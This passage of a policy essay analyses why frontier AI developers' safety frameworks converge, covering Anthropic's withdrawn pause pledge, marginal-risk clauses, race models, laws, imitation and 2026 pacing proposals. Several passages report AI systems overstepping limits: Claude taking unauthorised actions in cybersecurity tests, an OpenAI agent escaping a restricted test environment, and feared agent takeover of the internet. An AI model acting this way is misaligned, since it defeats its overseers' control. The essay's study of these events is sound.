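Elections recur every few years, but AI developers may not expect many more rounds of competition. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If a company believed that the first to succeed would stay ahead permanently, it would place little value on its reputation after that point. That is a serious problem for a pledge to pause, because the company would have to keep the pledge just when the models have become powerful enough to decide the race.

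### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of its framework, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards could keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment".

Anthropic's commitment was never quite unconditional. GovAI points to a footnote in the original that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Few readers seem to have given the footnote much weight. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

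Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) judged that its old approach had partly worked, because the policy had led it to build better filters against biological weapons and the safeguards for its current models had been affordable. But it gave three reasons why the approach would fail for more dangerous models.

Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politics had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic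 would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. RAND says the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

The main argument, though, is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). The cautious developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

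This reasoning is very close to that of Calvert's candidates. The strict developer in the earlier example abandons 0.7 because holding out for it would leave the standard at 0.4. Anthropic likewise argues that it should give up a commitment it believes in because keeping it would let companies that care less about safety shape the future. The argument may be sincere, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to make it.

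| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards are not ready, apart from the exception in the footnote | Anthropic is free to pause and would "strongly consider" it |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current models, though never clearly defined | Requirements for the next level only, with stricter measures recommended to the whole industry |
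| Safety plans | Commitments | A public list of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Carrying on despite high risk | Not allowed, apart from the same exception | Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risk |

In the last row, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if a major part of Anthropic's case for proceeding is that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, a comparison known as marginal risk.

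Anthropic has achieved several of the new goals. By April, it had launched research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how keeping data for longer could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its own filters. But the company sets these goals and assesses its own progress, so meeting them is weak evidence that it would keep a promise when doing so seriously harmed its interests.

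The later revisions have not restored the pledge. In version 3.1, Anthropic made it clearer that it may pause whenever it sees fit, and described this as a clarification, not a change. Version 3.4 reduced one internal check. Anthropic used to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees instead, because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive.

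### Was it a broken promise?

GovAI's commentators disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because of the pause pledge, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge, honoured it and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge but used the exception when the time came to pause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause, which GovAI prefers to a promise that won't be kept.

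GovAI still sees a real loss. Breaking the pledge to pause would have brought public outrage and perhaps intervention by regulators, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep it. There will not be the same reaction if Anthropic reports that a risk is unacceptable and defends the release anyway. GovAI worries about this less than others do, partly because it never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Voters in Alesina's model likewise don't expect a party to keep a promise that goes against its interest.

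Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding when the footnote made it conditional. Others argue that the pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, so dropping it broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the old commitments to pause as "implied" but agrees that moving away from them was the biggest change. Amodei, answering Calvin, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

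Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any pause was due, so it did not release a model that the pledge would have held back. Withdrawing a promise early usually does less harm than breaking it when it falls due, but people may already have made plans around it. Some employees and supporters probably chose Anthropic partly because of the pledge, and their complaint that it misled them seems fair even if the new policy is more honest. Dropping the pledge also makes Anthropic's next promise less believable, whatever the reasons.

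In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. In November, it delayed its next model, though none of its published commitments seems to have required it to. Someone judging by those commitments alone would have expected it to be less cautious at the end of the year than at the start.

### Did the change bring Anthropic closer to its rivals?

The rewrite moved Anthropic's written commitments away from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and toward those of companies such as Amazon and xAI, whose frameworks at the end of 2025 had no conditions for halting development. Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. It probably moved closer to its main rivals in stringency, because it had started out relatively strict and became looser.

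Downs's mechanism does not explain the change well. If customers had driven it, Anthropic should have been losing them to rivals with looser commitments. Instead, it was growing very fast, and according to Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, growth slowed only in the third quarter, months after the rewrite. Nor did Anthropic say it made the change because customers found the pledge too strict. A company might not admit to that reason, but customers had little cause to object to a pause that had never happened.

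The Pentagon is probably not an exception, even though Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum on the day version 3.0 came out. The Pentagon's demand was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused it. A comprehensive policy rewrite also takes much longer than a day, so the shared date is probably a coincidence.

Competition still mattered, since Anthropic feared that rivals would overtake it if it paused. But customers who leave for a more capable model are not asking for a looser safety framework. By its own argument, Anthropic would move toward its rivals' level of caution, even if the median customer wanted much more. If every rival had firm rules for pausing, the same argument would give Anthropic little reason to drop its own.

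### The Federal Trade Commission

The law, as well as reputation, can hold a company to its promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and has done so over broken promises. Snapchat told users that their messages would disappear, although recipients had simple ways to keep them, and settled with the FTC in 2014.

In 2026, the FTC began inquiries into AI developers, but an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. Whether a broken safety commitment would count as deception depends on what the company had claimed.

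The FTC generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. This standard suits claims about current practice better than pledges about the future. If a company told customers that it monitored a model and the monitoring was switched off, the claim would be false. But a company that sincerely pledged to pause and later changed its mind openly has not obviously deceived anyone. It could also argue that the pledge did not matter to customers' choices, since there is little sign that buyers compare frameworks.

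A company that changes a promise openly may still be liable for breaking the original. In 2004, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy and then renting out information that customers had provided under the old one. Those customers could not take their information back. It would be harder to say what a Claude subscriber had given Anthropic in return for the pledge to pause.

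Where penalties do apply, they can make promises believable without the future rounds that Alesina's argument relies on. In the example with squared losses, a strict developer that promised 0.7 and then did 1 would reduce its loss by 0.09, so an expected penalty above 0.09 would make the promise believable. But the developer could also avoid the penalty by promising less, as it could under California's requirement to follow a published framework. If every developer did this, their frameworks would become more alike because none would contain a promise precise enough to break.

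## Other causes of similar commitments

If every developer kept its promises vague to avoid penalties, their frameworks would become similar without any competition for the median customer. Commitments can also converge because developers tie their safeguards to one another's, obey the same laws, copy the same documents or react to the same accident. Each of these causes would make commitments converge at a different level of stringency, which would match the median customer's ideal point only by chance.

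### Clauses about competitors

Suppose a developer's model refuses to help people make biological weapons, and a rival then releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. The careful developer might decide that its safeguards no longer achieve much, since anyone it turns away can go to the rival. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already there.

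*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found this argument, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 (METR's twelve and one from Shanghai AI Lab). Microsoft compares its models with the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon's comparison with "existing tools" may or may not include rivals' models. Under Meta's framework, a model is a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be a critical risk.

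OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A comparison with two other developers' wording shows that the clause is narrower than Fortune reported.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
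|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Anthropic has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have strong safeguards |
| What follows | It may loosen its safeguards against that danger | It may lower the level of security it recommends | It has to match or exceed those competitors, and delay its models until it can |
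| Conditions | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, OpenAI must announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival | None in this passage | None, but Anthropic may lack the evidence to know when it applies |

Rivals' safeguards can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not use the clause. In the same framework, OpenAI tells its internal safety group to consider other companies' dangerous models, and the safeguards on them, whenever it judges whether a release is safe enough. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, but has not promised to announce this routine comparison.

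Google DeepMind's clause was broader in February 2025, when the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry uses them. That argument supports regulating all developers as much as it supports loosening commitments.

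Anthropic used to have a loosening clause too. Its current policy has commitments to be more cautious in certain circumstances, though Anthropic also has less need for permission to loosen now that it has dropped its pledge to pause. Besides the commitment in the table, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay its models until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

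In an example with three equally capable developers, the stringency levels of their commitments are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the median customer wants 0.4. One possible rule, like OpenAI's, lets a developer loosen its commitments until they are only slightly stricter than its loosest rival's. Another, like Anthropic's, requires a developer to match its strictest rival, provided that all its rivals are reasonably strict.

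| Rule | Developers that adopt it | Levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen to 0.05 above the loosest rival | Those at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 |
| Match the strictest rival if all rivals are at 0.5 or more | Those at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Match the strictest rival if all rivals are at 0.5 or more | All three | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In the last row, the developer at 0.3 sees that both its rivals are above 0.5, so it has to move up to 0.8. The developer at 0.6 then has only strict rivals, so it has to move up too.

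Customers don't influence any of these results, so every number in the table would stay the same if the median customer's ideal point moved from 0.4 to 0.7. Someone who saw the developers gather around 0.35 might still attribute this to Downs's mechanism, because 0.35 happens to be close to 0.4.

The developer with the loosest commitments can lower the other two developers' commitments to its own level without agreeing to anything, but they can raise its commitments only if it also adopts the matching rule. Anthropic's promise to match therefore has little effect while one capable rival remains careless.

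### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues accept that strict safeguards may achieve little when a similar model lacks them, but doubt that developers can tell when this is so. In 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and judging a rival's model is harder still. A rival may also keep its security measures secret, so a developer, especially one under commercial pressure, could wrongly conclude that the rival's security is weak and loosen its own safeguards unnecessarily.

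The argument also assumes that a dangerous user loses nothing by switching to the careless rival. That is true only if the user knows the rival's model can help, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

For other dangers, the number of models and users matters too. A model that gives harmful health advice hurts more people if more people use it, whatever its competitors do. If each carelessly trained model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent with two such models and almost 10 percent with ten. The case for loosening is much stronger for weapons, because one unguarded model may be enough for an attacker.

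Even if each company judged the effect of its own changes accurately, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Suppose ten companies loosen their safeguards one after another, each raising the total risk by a tenth and considering that too little to matter. The total risk would then be about 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise "meaningfully" would not prevent this if every company applied it only to its own latest change.

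Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, when working at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's illness. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all five liable.

### A race without customers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a more extreme way for rivals to become alike in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner matters. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

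A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the other team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so it lets the leader win if s is at most d/e. The leader therefore chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is higher than 1. The table shows the result when e is 0.5.

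| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

As the follower catches up, the two teams become more alike and less safe. Evenly matched teams both choose zero safety, even though neither wants a disaster and there are no customers to please. Reducing the enmity between teams, e, makes them much safer. When the leader has an advantage of 0.2, halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

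Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can also increase the danger, as can teams knowing more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much caution it would have to give up to win. Because the harmful information in their model is about capabilities, this finding is not a reason to hide safety work.

The model is too pessimistic to be a forecast for AI companies because it has a single winner, a single finishing line, and no precautions that also make an AI system more useful. It also describes safety effort, which could fall while every published commitment stayed the same. But it explains Anthropic's promise to be more careful when it has a clear lead, since a company that is ahead can give up some of its advantage to improve safety. However, Anthropic may rarely be in that position. In the essay announcing the company's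 six-week delay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

### Laws

Voters can influence developers' safety commitments through laws. Legislators answer to everyone who can vote for them, including people who never use AI but could be harmed by it. If a legislature had to choose one minimum level of stringency for all developers, and its members had single-peaked preferences, Black's theorem would apply directly, and the median member's preferred level would beat any other in a majority vote.

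A legal minimum, however, raises only the developers below it, so their commitments can still differ. If the law required at least 0.5, developers at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 would move to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. They would end up nearly identical only if the stricter two also had loosening clauses that let them fall to 0.55. All three would then be close to what legislators wanted, although they had never competed for votes.

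Laws so far regulate which topics developers' safety commitments must cover much more than how strict the commitments must be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models take an enormous amount of computing to train. These companies must explain in their safety frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, protect model weights, use outside assessors and respond to serious incidents, but they decide for themselves where the thresholds are.

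The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what the Code requires. Signatories must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when the models might reach it.

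When laws differ, companies may converge on the strictest one that applies to them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety protocols, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A company that wanted one procedure for the whole country would have to use New York's deadline.

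OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to California's SB 53 and the EU Code, and the framework follows their wording closely. It counts a risk as severe if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. Its description of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, and SB 53's definition lists the same four crimes. Its four risk categories are the same as those in the EU Code.

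The Code is also the best explanation for why OpenAI returned manipulation to its list of risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, and brought the subject back only in the document it wrote for regulators. If customers had wanted OpenAI to take manipulation more seriously, it would probably have changed its main framework too. But the Code did not make OpenAI do much about manipulation, since METR's example calls for a measurable level of risk that OpenAI's document lacks.

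Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the Code, which may have influenced that decision too. If so, the two companies have the same heading because of an EU regulator, and they differ in what they chose to put under it.

Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. It wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important, and deliberately does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk in that policy. A measure of convergence should therefore compare companies' legal documents with each other and their voluntary frameworks with each other, because the legal documents could become almost interchangeable while the voluntary frameworks diverged.

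The Code has a competitor clause of its own. According to METR's example, a developer has to meet the Code's requirements for protecting model weights only if its model is at least as capable as every open-weight model on the market. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one anybody can download. But the release of a powerful open-weight model could then relieve several companies of the same duty at once. Williams and colleagues think the Code is less clear about whether developers may use such comparisons to relax their safeguards against misuse and accidents.

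In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, accept outside testing and give embedded evaluators broad access. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that such a law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. The proposed law could narrow the differences in stringency much more than SB 53 does, since it would restrict what companies do as well as require documents.

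### Imitation

Organisations also become alike by copying. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so similar, even when this does not make them more efficient. They attributed it partly to pressure from governments and other powerful bodies. They also argued that organisations copy apparently successful ones when they are unsure what works, and that professionals with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to every employer.

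AI safety has plenty of the uncertainty that encourages copying. Nobody knows exactly how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous, so a company writing its first framework has good reason to start with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If the company turns out to be wrong, it will find it easier to defend a mistake that everyone else made too.

Templates make it very easy for companies to write similar commitments. The Seoul commitments specified which parts a framework should have, and METR has released an example framework into the public domain, in an editable format with sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be sufficient and that the Code does not prescribe the thresholds in its example, but a busy compliance department might still use both.

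One of those thresholds depends on what leading developers have done. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated a recent model as possibly capable enough to help non-experts with biological weapons. Under METR's example wording, a company would presume that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the threshold, unless new evidence shows otherwise. The company would then be adopting its competitors' judgment without having to study the danger itself.

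METR also drew on its own list of elements common to existing frameworks when it wrote the example. If companies use the example, their frameworks will contain those elements, and later counts of common elements will partly measure METR's influence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already draws on METR's original proposal for such policies and on industry best practices, as OpenAI acknowledges.

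The clauses about competitors may have spread by imitation too. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its conditional wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a similar provision in April. But the three companies also faced the same competition from less careful developers, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently. OpenAI's version has safeguards that Google DeepMind's lacks, such as the promise to stay more protective than the rival, so OpenAI at least did not copy Google DeepMind's text.

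Employees can spread ideas between companies without a template. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies joined a call in July for developers to control the pace of AI. When staff at rival companies sign the same petition, their employers hear the same demand at the same time. If employers gave in because they feared losing staff, this would be closer to Downs's mechanism, with engineers choosing between companies as voters choose between parties. DiMaggio and Powell's explanation requires only that managers in different companies agree with their engineers about good practice.

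Developers that imitate each other converge on whatever is in the most admired company's framework or the most convenient template. Imitation should make their headings and definitions much more alike than their costly safeguards, because copying a paragraph takes little effort. The frameworks published by the end of 2025 fit this pattern well. However, the laws so far would also produce similar headings, and the two causes are hard to separate because METR's template is itself based on the EU Code.

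### Accidents and the autumn of 2026

A serious accident can make several companies more cautious at once. In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still seemed to disagree about slowing down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide the rules.

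The Hugging Face breach then forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Altman, who also said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

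Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and let each team return only when it had met set criteria. But according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had started moving engineers in April, so the Hugging Face breach probably does not fully explain the reassignments.

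In September, Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators broad access. The second, limiting the pace of progress, would require companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments.

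Amodei had good reason to make slowing down depend on others doing the same. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. But if each promises to slow down only when the other does too, and evaluators can confirm that both have done so, both can slow down and get 3 without risking being left behind.

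A deal of this kind would make the companies' commitments identical, at whatever level they negotiated. Any company could refuse to sign, so the least willing would have the most influence. Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

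On 30 November, both companies published new proposals. Anthropic announced its six-week delay and other measures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* put forward two principles. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) can exceed human abilities, though these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. It also wants developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

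| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it did alone | Delayed training its next model, moved over 100 technical staff to safety-related projects, and agreed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment |
| What it wants for everyone | A law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and other limits on the pace of AI | Shared limits on the capability of superintelligence |
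| What remains uncertain | Whether the 14-day wait, which is an experiment, will continue | Where the first limit would be, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that broke it |

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the reassigned Anthropic staff came from the teams that do most to advance its models. That is a sacrifice, as was OpenAI's pause, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost". But neither company has promised to keep making such sacrifices if its rivals do not. OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind.

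Critics doubt that these steps slow AI down much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or highly capable AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
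| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all office work |

The first estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. These figures are all medians from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Fortune in September that the companies were making "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable across the industry.

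That complaint matters for convergence because two companies can pause in the same autumn without changing their published commitments, if neither has committed to pausing in similar circumstances next year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for everyone else have become more alike since June, because both companies now want common limits on powerful AI. They still disagree about what to limit. Anthropic's waiting period restricts how companies use a new model, while OpenAI's proposal restricts how capable a model can be.

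OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed this and published OpenAI's scores the week before the statement of 30 November, so the statement was more than a quick reply to Anthropic. If the race model is right, publishing such scores without an enforceable limit could make matters worse, because each company would know how close its rivals were.

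Customers seem to have had little influence on these decisions. OpenAI paused in September because an agent had escaped, and Anthropic said it was holding itself to a higher standard of safety. Both may also have been trying to reassure worried customers, but they acted before there was much sign of customers leaving over these incidents.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can operate at once, and some of them would have the same effect. After a bad accident, for example, customers might want stricter safeguards, legislators might require them, and frightened executives might adopt them even without that pressure. If developers tighten their commitments before customers' wishes or the law have changed, the accident itself is more likely to be the cause. The clearest evidence for Downs's mechanism would come from a period when customers changed their minds but there was no new law,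 accident or careless rival.

| Cause | Where commitments would meet | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for the median customer (the Downs prediction) | The median customer's ideal point | A developer that loses customers over its framework revises it next, toward what they wanted, and commitments shift when customers' wishes do |
| Clauses that allow loosening | At or just above the loosest capable rival | Stricter developers loosen soon after a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and point to that model as the reason |
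| Clauses that require matching | The strictest rival | One developer's improvement spreads to the others, but only when no capable rival is careless |
| A race to be first | A low level, and lower as rivals draw level | Safety effort falls when the leader's advantage shrinks and recovers when it grows, even if the published text stays the same |
| Law | The legal minimum, or the strictest law that applies | Changes come near legal deadlines, use the law's wording, and appear in companies that share no customers |
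| Imitation | The leading company's text or a popular template | Wording and headings match much more closely than costly safeguards do |
| A shared accident | Whatever would have prevented the last accident | Several companies change within weeks, mostly in ways related to the accident, and may relax later |
| Coordination | A negotiated level that the least willing company accepts | The same commitments take effect together and lapse if one company withdraws |
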